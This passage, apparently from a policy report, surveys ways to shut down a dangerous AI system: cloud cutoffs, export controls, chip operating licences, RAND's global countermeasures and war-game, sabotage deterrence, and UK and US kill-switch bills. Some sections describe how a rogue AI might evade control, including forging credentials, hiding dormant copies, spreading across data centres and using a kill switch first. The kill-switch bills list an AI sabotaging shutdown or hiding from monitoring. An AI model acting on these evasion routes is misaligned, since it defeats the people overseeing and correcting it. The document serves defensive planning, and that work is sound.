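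Four suppliers could stop the developer if they co-ordinated, but doing so could expose them to an antitrust claim. Parler accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to restrain trade, and the claim failed at that stage because Parler had no evidence of any agreement. An AWS executive swore that the company never discusses one customer with another. If four rivals agreed to cut off the same AI company, that company would have the evidence Parler lacked. The suppliers might still win in court, since the agreement would also have to be found unreasonable, but their lawyers would probably want a government order first.

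### Identifying customers and rehearsing a stop

Two proposals from 2024 would have made providers better prepared to cut off customers. In January the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September would have gone further by requiring companies that rent out enough computing to train a very large model to identify the customer and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

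Such a capability is of little use unless the provider has tried it. Staff would need to know who may give the order, which accounts belong to the customer and which other services depend on those accounts. With the customer's consent, a provider could rehearse on a few of the customer's spare machines, measure how long the stop takes and check whether the customer's systems automatically restart elsewhere.

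However, a provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer's software is doing. Microsoft knew that it was supplying the Israeli defence ministry. In Colgan and colleagues' colocation scenario, the rogue agent creates new credentials under its firm's verified billing account, so a provider checking the customer's identity would find a legitimate company paying its bills. The provider could learn more by inspecting customers' work, but many customers would object, and those with the most to hide could encrypt their work or go elsewhere.

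A rule for customers large enough to train a frontier model would cover a few dozen companies, most of them already well known. It would miss someone running a stolen copy of such a model on one rented eight-chip server. If the size threshold were low enough to include that server, providers would have to check a great many universities and small firms.

A well-rehearsed stop procedure could also be misused by an impostor, or by a government in a dispute unrelated to safety. Foreign customers already worry about this, and Nayara's two days without email gave them more reason to. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider giving the federal government a voice in such decisions, but warns that they could restrict companies too hastily.

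Microsoft now considers what customers are doing as well as who they are. After the Unit 8200 affair, it began strengthening its checks before signing national-security contracts and promised to review how its policies apply when the work changes. Employees can now report concerns anonymously, which might have helped with Unit 8200, since some of Microsoft's engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence. Anonymous reporting would help less if an AI agent changed its activities without telling anybody.

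The proposals would probably help most with customers between these extremes, such as the mid-sized firm in the colocation scenario. Such a firm may have only one supplier and little influence over its contract. If its agent went wrong, a provider that knew which machines were the firm's and had practised stopping them could act within minutes of a credible warning.

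## Cutting off chips: export controls and chips that need a licence to run

Cloud providers can cut off only the machines they rent out, but they and the developers buy AI chips from the same few companies. A government with power over those companies can stop a buyer from getting more chips, as the United States has tried to do to China since October 2022. The chips the buyer already has keep running, so some researchers propose that future chips should need an operating licence, a signed permission that a chip must renew at intervals to keep working.

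### The supply chain behind an AI server

Chipmaking begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. A fabrication plant, or fab, uses them to make chips, usually to another company's design. Each AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory from other factories. An assembler then builds the finished chips into servers.

| Step | Leading firm | Rough share in 2025 |
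|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of contract chipmaking, about 90% for the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | Between half and two-thirds |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 80% to 90% |
| AI server assembly | Foxconn (Taiwan) | About 40%, by its own estimate |

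Nvidia's share has probably fallen since then, because developers such as Anthropic are using more of Google's chips. ASML's position is more secure, because a buyer that Nvidia turns away can look for another chip designer, but no other company sells machines like ASML's. US rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so the US government can restrict sales by Dutch and Taiwanese companies too.

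### What the controls have stopped

Export rules from October 2022 and October 2023 restrict the sale to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and other controls cover ASML's most advanced machines (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nvidia said in August 2026 that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

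The US government nearly undid much of this itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, one generation behind the still-banned Blackwell chips. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is enough for about 110,000 eight-chip servers. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

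### Megaspeed and the rented chips

Chinese companies have got round the controls mainly by smuggling chips into China, or by renting chips in data centres abroad, which the rules did not prevent.

US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, was involved in smuggling. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. AI capacity costs $50 billion per gigawatt, so this would equip a data centre of roughly 100 MW. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating it but has not charged it.

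The investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. That was 17 months after Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, had stopped selling to it. Megaspeed now needs a US licence to buy advanced chips, and officials will normally refuse one.

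Politics seems to have influenced the timing. In late October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. No court has tested the claim, and China's foreign ministry calls the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

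The listing does not switch off any machines that Megaspeed already owns. Malaysia may do more to stop the ones on its territory, because it plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, and chips are of little use without somewhere to house them.

In mid-November Commerce also issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through overseas data centres. The rule could work faster than a ban on sales, as long as the data centres know who is really renting.

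### Half the chips left after seven years

Suppose a government completely cuts off a developer's supply of chips, and 9% of its working chips fail each year. The share left after *n* years is 0.91ⁿ:

0.91⁷ = 0.52

0.91⁸ = 0.47

So about half the chips are still working after seven years. The 9% comes from Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model. On 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days:

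220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

This is probably too high for permanent failures, since technicians can often return a faulty chip to service. On the other hand, chips may fail more often as they age. The answer changes a good deal with the rate:

| Chips failing each year | Time until half are left |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years |

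Even at 20%, a supply cut is far too slow to count as a shutdown, and it mainly affects growth. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. A developer that lost its supply at the start of that period would finish with 83% of its original chips. A competitor that started with the same capacity and kept pace with the forecast would finish with about 12 times as much as the first developer. The first developer could keep serving its existing models but would find it hard to train a competitive new one.

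The same paper proposes applying this to everyone, through a worldwide moratorium on producing AI chips. Rival states could check compliance fairly easily, because fabs are visible to satellites and use a lot of electricity. According to the paper, the technology for verifying that a fab has shut down is ready, while controls built into chips don't yet have even working prototypes. A moratorium would help most if it began before the world had built enough chips for dangerous AI, because chips already built would keep running for years.

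Once the equipment has been sold, a fab is easier to weaken than a data centre, because lithography machines need regular servicing from their maker. An early version of the Match Act, a bill now before Congress, would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current version would let them do so with US permission, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, so Washington would still have some power over machines that China has already bought. But slowing a fab only reduces the supply of new chips.

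### How an operating licence would work

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to control chips after their sale in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A chip would stop unless somebody kept giving it permission to run:

1. The manufacturer builds a security module into every high-performance AI chip for data centres.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that particular chip and signs it with a secret digital key. The module can check the signature but cannot produce one.
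3. The module checks the licence, and also checks that the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, is genuine and up to date.
4. If everything is in order, the chip runs normally until the licence expires.
5. The owner then needs a new licence. Without one, the module blocks the chip.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing scheme. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number that prevents reuse, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The chip counts the cycles down and halts at zero. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second. He suggests that a regulator should decide on licences because a manufacturer might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

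A chip that needs a licence to run can work without an internet connection, because its owner can request the licence by email and load it by hand. The chip stops when no new licence arrives, so the regulator can shut it down without finding it or sending it a signal. The need to do this is one of the main obstacles to other kinds of shutdown. If every suitable chip needed a licence, an AI system would gain little by copying itself to another country, because the chips there would stop too.

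Suppose every licence lasts 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. If the regulator stops renewing, one-thirtieth of the chips stop each day:

After 15 days: 1 − 15/30 = 50% still running

After 30 days: 1 − 30/30 = 0% still running

If the regulator stops renewing licences, half the computing capacity shuts down in 15 days, compared with about seven years when only the supply of new chips stops. But a single copy of a model could survive until almost the last day by moving to the chips with the most time left on their licences. That might be acceptable for halting a long training run, but it is slow for stopping an agent that is attacking hospitals. Daily licences would cut the wait to a day, but a day-long breakdown at the regulator would then stop every chip in the world that depended on it.

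The calculation assumes that owners have no spare licences. Petrie's 2024 design would ideally let a chip store several to avoid interruptions, so a regulator would have to limit how many it issued in advance. In his later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the chip generates a new random number for each request, and a licence works only with that number. The chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever it loses power. After a brief power cut, these chips would therefore stay off until the regulator licensed them again, whereas ordinary chips can restart as soon as the power returns.

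A regulator could refuse licences for only the chips a dangerous system was using, if it knew which they were. Otherwise, it would have to refuse licences to everyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a milder option in which an unlicensed chip runs at reduced capacity. This would do less harm to bystanders, but a slowed chip might still be able to run the dangerous model.

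Licences could also have conditions. Tim Fist, one of the three CNAS researchers behind the proposal, told Wired that developers might be able to deploy a model only if it scored well enough on a safety evaluation (Knight 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

### What today's chips can do

Many of the parts needed for a chip licensing system already exist. iPhones use security hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS says some companies already sell hardware that needs a licence to operate. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, will not start with altered firmware and can block a return to older versions. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 probably had the features a basic licensing system needs. He estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof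 of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six.

He also thought licensing would be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its graphics cards in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. That precedent is not very encouraging, though, since miners had got round the limit by 2022.

The hard part is making licences work against an owner who wants to defeat them. Manufacturers mostly design chip security features for customers who want the protection, not to resist a well-funded opponent with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. If the firms began in December 2026, licensing would become widespread between mid-2032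 and the end of 2034.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make tampering impractical by spreading the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each verify the licence separately and control some function that the chip needs. One circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Nobody has reported a working chip that uses this design.

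The chips' security may not need to be perfect. CNAS suggests starting with chips that visibly show tampering, and Ansari argues for the same standard, comparing it to international monitoring of nuclear material by inspectors. This works where inspectors can visit. It might also be enough if people lost control of an AI system in a data centre whose owner co-operates, because the system would probably need human help to alter a chip physically. It would do little to stop a government that had decided to run its chips without permission.

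### The objection that somebody else could use the switch

Nvidia publicly rejected the idea in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips did not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that such controls would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He considered remote-wipe functions on phones different because the owner chooses whether to use them.

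He was writing days after China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American calls to put tracking in exported chips and to claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a back door. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the chip.

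CNAS replies that licensing needs no secret access and no monitoring of what users do. The owner would know about the licence before buying the chip. CNAS (2024) later cited Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a hardware control that protects customers. Disclosure answers the charge of secrecy, but it would hardly reassure a Chinese buyer whose chips Americans could still turn off. Petrie hoped that licensing would let Nvidia sell to customers that export controls now exclude. The H20 dispute suggests that some of those customers, or their governments, would refuse the chips, and that even a rumour of a switch can reduce sales.

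Reber's point about hackers is harder to answer. Someone who stole the signing key could license chips without limit, and someone who destroyed every copy of it could permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. That might do more damage than many of the AI systems the switch was meant to stop. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also suggests requiring several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence.

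Requiring several signatures protects against a single thief or government, but it makes a shutdown easier to cause. If a licence needs six signatures out of nine, any four regulators can stop the chips by withholding theirs. A group of countries that wanted a fast emergency stop might welcome this, but a hospital or bank that relied on the chips probably would not, and neither would a country outside the group, especially after the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

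### Chips without a licence

New chip designs would not change the chips that Nvidia has already sold, but Petrie thinks a firmware update could add basic licensing to some of them. Governments could require the update, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. A large American cloud provider would probably comply, but a smuggler would not, and a Chinese company that expected no further deliveries would have no reason to.

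Growth in the number of chips would reduce this problem if licensing began soon. If the number increased tenfold in two years and all the new chips needed licences, the surviving old chips would make up about 8% of the total (0.83 ÷ 10). A regulator could then stop most of the world's AI computing, and the remaining 8% would be too small for many of the largest training runs. But it would still include a great many eight-chip servers, each able to run a copy of a finished model.

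Chips from outside the licensing system are a more lasting problem. CNAS argued in 2024 that only a few countries would have to agree, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan dominate the supply chain. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the hardware. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and its chips would not need an American licence.

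### The Chip Security Act

Congress is closer to requiring chip tracking than chip licences, though tracking would not switch a chip off. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop them being diverted to countries such as China. As drafted, it allowed for tracking through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

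In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment, but on 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips.

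On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. The bill is also set to include the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three was law when Eastland reported this, but their chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

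Tracking chips could help with a shutdown by showing officials where to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one method, in which servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 200 km away. In practice the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate from the research centre CSET reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore has ended up in Shanghai, but not to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia, or to identify which building's power to cut.

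## Copies in many places: RAND's study of worldwide countermeasures

Tracking chips could help officials find an AI system, but if it runs at many sites, they also have to stop it at every one. If they were 99% reliable at each site, instead of the 95% assumed earlier, and the sites were again independent, their chance of stopping it everywhere would be:

10 sites: 0.99¹⁰ = 90%

100 sites: 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

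With 100 sites, an average of one would keep running. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, officials would need about 99.9% reliability at each.

In practice, the sites would probably not be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or information. If one agency sends every shutdown order over one network and the network fails, all 100 sites keep running. If every failure had a shared cause, officials would stop all 100 sites 99% of the time and none of them the other 1%. The chance of complete success would rise from 37% to 99%, but a failure would leave every copy running instead of one or two.

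The first shutdowns could also alert operators elsewhere, or the AI itself, which would make later shutdowns less reliable. A surviving copy could spread again, so stopping 99 sites out of 100 might only delay the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore treats containing a system and eliminating it as separate steps. A contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices, and these could restart once officials relaxed the emergency measures.

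### Nuclear explosions in space

If officials cannot stop every site separately, they might look for a measure that affects all of them at once. Vermeer (2025) assesses three such measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, an American think tank. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it might survive without people to maintain it, and that officials have already established that it is about to cause a catastrophe. He chose measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, so he left out power cuts at individual data centres. He also left out conventional strikes on power stations and computing sites, because he thought they would be difficult to carry out worldwide.

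The most destructive of the three is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion in space that induces high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts this would reliably destroy the computers running the AI. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The effect on real equipment is probably impossible to know without setting off a pulse.

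One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 km². The world has about 150 million km² of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The pulses could also wreck electricity grids, which people need at least as much as the AI does. An AI with shielded machines or good backups might recover before its opponents did. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and fire back. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using a pulse would hold. If officials knew where the AI was running, he says, they would probably do better to cut power to those data centres or the surrounding region.

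### Shutting down the internet

Governments might try to shut down the internet to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and co-ordinating the ones it had. Vermeer considers three parts of the internet that they might try to disable.

| Part of the internet | Who would have to act | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks find paths for traffic | Nearly all the largest carriers, most of them probably outside the United States | Traffic over smaller and private networks |
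| The domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses | The 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Most lookups for about a day, using stored records, and anything that uses numeric addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Operators of more than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred cables | Satellite links, private links and connections within countries |

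He considers the domain name system the easiest of these to disable, because the three organisations based outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But people need website names far more than software does, so losing the system might barely affect a capable AI. He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time to be useful.

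Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every existing copy running. People would have to find and remove the copies without the internet, while payments, emergency services and industrial control systems might be failing.

Much of this pessimism depends on how capable the AI is. Vermeer imagines an AI that could set up its own routes through the remaining networks. A weaker system that relied on ordinary cloud services would be much easier to cut off, but also much less likely to justify shutting down the internet.

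### AI tools against a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue system. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but it is highly speculative.

One type of program, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing time that the rogue AI needs. These programs would have to keep modifying themselves to survive the AI's countermeasures. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch so that people could turn them off after the crisis, but points out that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

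The other type, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue system and remove them. Governments and companies could give it whole data centres to run on, a large advantage over the rogue AI, which would have to take computing power from machines that people were defending. But it might need a lot of independence to beat a capable opponent, and Vermeer is not sure its operators could allow that and still control it.

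Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and agreeing plans with other countries beforehand. The paper is a preliminary study of measures that one country could take alone and in a hurry, so it does not show that a widespread AI would be unstoppable. Vermeer says that countries with agreed plans could act quickly within their own territory, with less damage. Gruetzemacher adds that officials would be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they knew that food, medicine and essential power supplies would survive it.

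### What every copy needs

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes tests in which AI models were, by late 2025, getting better at several of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet. The tests used controlled, simplified settings, so they don't establish whether models could do this in the real world. Any AI that tried would face several practical limits.

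The AI could run on one server with eight suitable chips, but not on an ordinary office computer or phone. Spreading the model across many such devices over the internet would make it very slow. Most suitable servers are in data centres, and their owners have usually paid a lot for them and want to use them.

The AI would also need money, unless it stole the computing power. If chips rent for $4 an hour each, 100 eight-chip servers cost:

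100 × 8 × $4 × 24 hours = $76,800 a day

That is about $2.3 million a month, and a cloud provider would want to know who was paying. This is less of an obstacle for an agent that can charge its computing to a legitimate company's account, as in Colgan and colleagues' colocation scenario, though somebody at the company might still question the bill.

Copying the model takes bandwidth. At 100 megabits per second, a speed typical of a small office, a 1-terabyte file of weights (8 trillion bits) takes:

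8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A data centre's connection is much faster than an office's, so bandwidth limits where an AI can spread more than whether it can spread. A long transfer from an office would also give the network's staff time to notice it.

The more work the copies do, the more likely they are to be discovered. Hundreds of busy servers could do a lot of harm, but they would also produce bills, network traffic and complaints from owners whose machines had slowed down. An idle copy in storage might go unnoticed for years. It would do no harm in that time, but officials could not be sure they had removed the system until they found it.

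Over longer periods, the AI would also depend on people for repairs and replacement chips. Gruetzemacher argues that to operate at global scale without people, an AI would need to control data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots. He thinks defenders could use these physical needs to regain control without outsmarting the AI. For example, they could design energy infrastructure so that people can always shut it down by hand.

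Because of these limits, spreading a powerful AI worldwide is much harder than copying a file, and defenders have several chances to interrupt it. These limits offer less protection against a few well-hidden copies, or against an AI whose human supporters provide the servers and pay the bills.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Before governments could use any of these measures, they would have to agree on what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with a total of 50 participants playing the president's national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were researchers.

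In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI, each of which called for a different response. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war, which would require the United States to prepare for further Chinese action, possibly around Taiwan. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to co-operate quickly with China to lock down networks, but they did not think the United States could do this while also preparing for Chinese action.

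Participants found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible for the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But in every run they questioned whether the government could shut down the affected vehicles, robots and other machines on a large scale, because it would need help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. They also wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so that it could be disconnected before the attackers reached it.

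In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that had spread worldwide. The participants now disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, but others objected that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis. The two groups that discussed this did not reach agreement.

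The exercise is weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the AI's spread into the scenario. It is better evidence of how long a government might hesitate. The difficulty of identifying the attacker is also realistic. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker at first either, and that case involved two American companies, where there was no reason for war.

### Sabotage between rival states

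A shutdown order has no force in another country's data centres. A government that thinks a rival's AI project is dangerous, and cannot persuade the rival to stop it, may consider sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading AI powers are already close to deterring one another with this threat. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each can destroy the other.

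Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one country tried to build it to dominate the others, its rivals would have reason to interfere, because the AI could escape control and endanger everyone, or obey that country and give it power over them. The rivals might respond with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a physical strike on a data centre. If each country expected this, none would try to dominate the others.

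The threat of sabotage is plausible for frontier training sites, which are hard to hide. Sabotage would do much less against a finished model, which may already have copies elsewhere. It could therefore delay a dangerous system but probably not stop one that had spread.

The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. A country whose data centre was attacked might retaliate against the attacker's data centres, or against something more important. Participants in RAND's exercise were ready to treat a Chinese cyberattack as an act of war, and Chinese officials might well view an American one the same way. The Iranian strikes on AWS in March 2026 show that a country will attack commercial data centres in wartime, but they are poor evidence of what would happen in peacetime.

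To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, allow some outside scrutiny of their data centres and build them far from cities. Remote sites would reduce civilian deaths from a strike, but might also make one more tempting. It is harder to decide when an AI project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. A missile launch is fairly easy to recognise, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like one that won't. A nervous government might therefore strike too early, or wait until its rival had finished and copied the model. Hendrycks and colleagues include setting these thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

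A government that has lost control of its AI might welcome foreign help in shutting the system down, while one that is deliberately using its AI to gain power would resist. Outsiders might not know which they were dealing with, and a government that had lost control might be reluctant to admit it.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more defensive approach. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to slow AI development or win a race. A country that could withstand an attack would have less reason to strike first. But data centres and networks that were harder for a rival to disable might also be harder for their own government to shut down.

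## Bills that would give governments a shutdown power in Britain and the United States

A government can act quickly against an AI system on its own territory only if the law lets it. In 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress proposed several shutdown powers, but none appears to have become law by early December. The proposals differ most in who would act. A British amendment would require the data centre to act, the main American bill would require the company offering the model to do so, and another American bill would leave the decision to the developer.

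### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British proposals are amendments to a bill that would update the rules for protecting services such as energy, transport and health care from cyberattack. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a kill switch. According to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, the bill had reached its report stage in the House of Commons, when all MPs can propose changes, by May 2026.

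Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would let the Secretary of State turn off an AI system, or a whole data centre, if the system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises and install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming. The government would give an operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, supported the amendment, but the government did not.

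Giving the operator notice of a shutdown is fair, but it is risky if the AI system or its owner might use the time to copy the model's weights elsewhere. In an emergency, "as much as possible" would have to mean almost no notice.

In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, sought a similar power in the House of Lords and defended it as a safety net, ITPro reported. On 4 September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*), but by 14 September the government had rejected a kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

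The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece by Smith (2026), describes what sound like much wider powers. It says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. It also says a foreign developer could fall under the rules simply because a British energy company used its model.

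Neither account mentions an emergency shutdown. Inspections might reveal a danger earlier, but they would not stop a system already causing harm. The amendment also depends on later regulations and a consultation with industry, so ministers were unlikely to be using it by December. The bill was at report stage in the Lords, close to the end of its passage through Parliament, when Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* described its progress.

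### The two American bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system, or a product containing one, and meet two thresholds. Developing the system must have taken computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If chips rent for $4 an hour each, the computing threshold works out as follows:

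$100,000,000 ÷ $4 = 25,000,000 chip-hours

25,000,000 ÷ (10,000 chips × 24 hours) = 104 days

A training run on 10,000 chips would cross the threshold after about three and a half months. If rental prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before the law applied, although the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definition every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off one account or all users, and shut the model down completely. The company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is any of these:

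- The AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage through behaviour its developer or operator did not intend.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order action in proportion to the incident after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, tell users, and preserve the model's weights and records. The department would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site. Keeping the weights preserves evidence but also leaves the company able to restart the model, so these checks would matter for as long as the order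 lasted.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Companies would decide whether to use the switch, and the government could not order them to, according to Anews. On 16 September Kennedy tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The bill could still go through committee, but even before the attempt, senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

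The prospects for H.R. 9917 are a little better. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will control the chamber.

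The table compares the proposals. For the British kill switch, the details are those of Sobel's version.

| | Sobel and Clement-Jones amendments | British government's amendment | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Ministers choose when to inspect or test | A covered incident that has already occurred | The company's own judgement |
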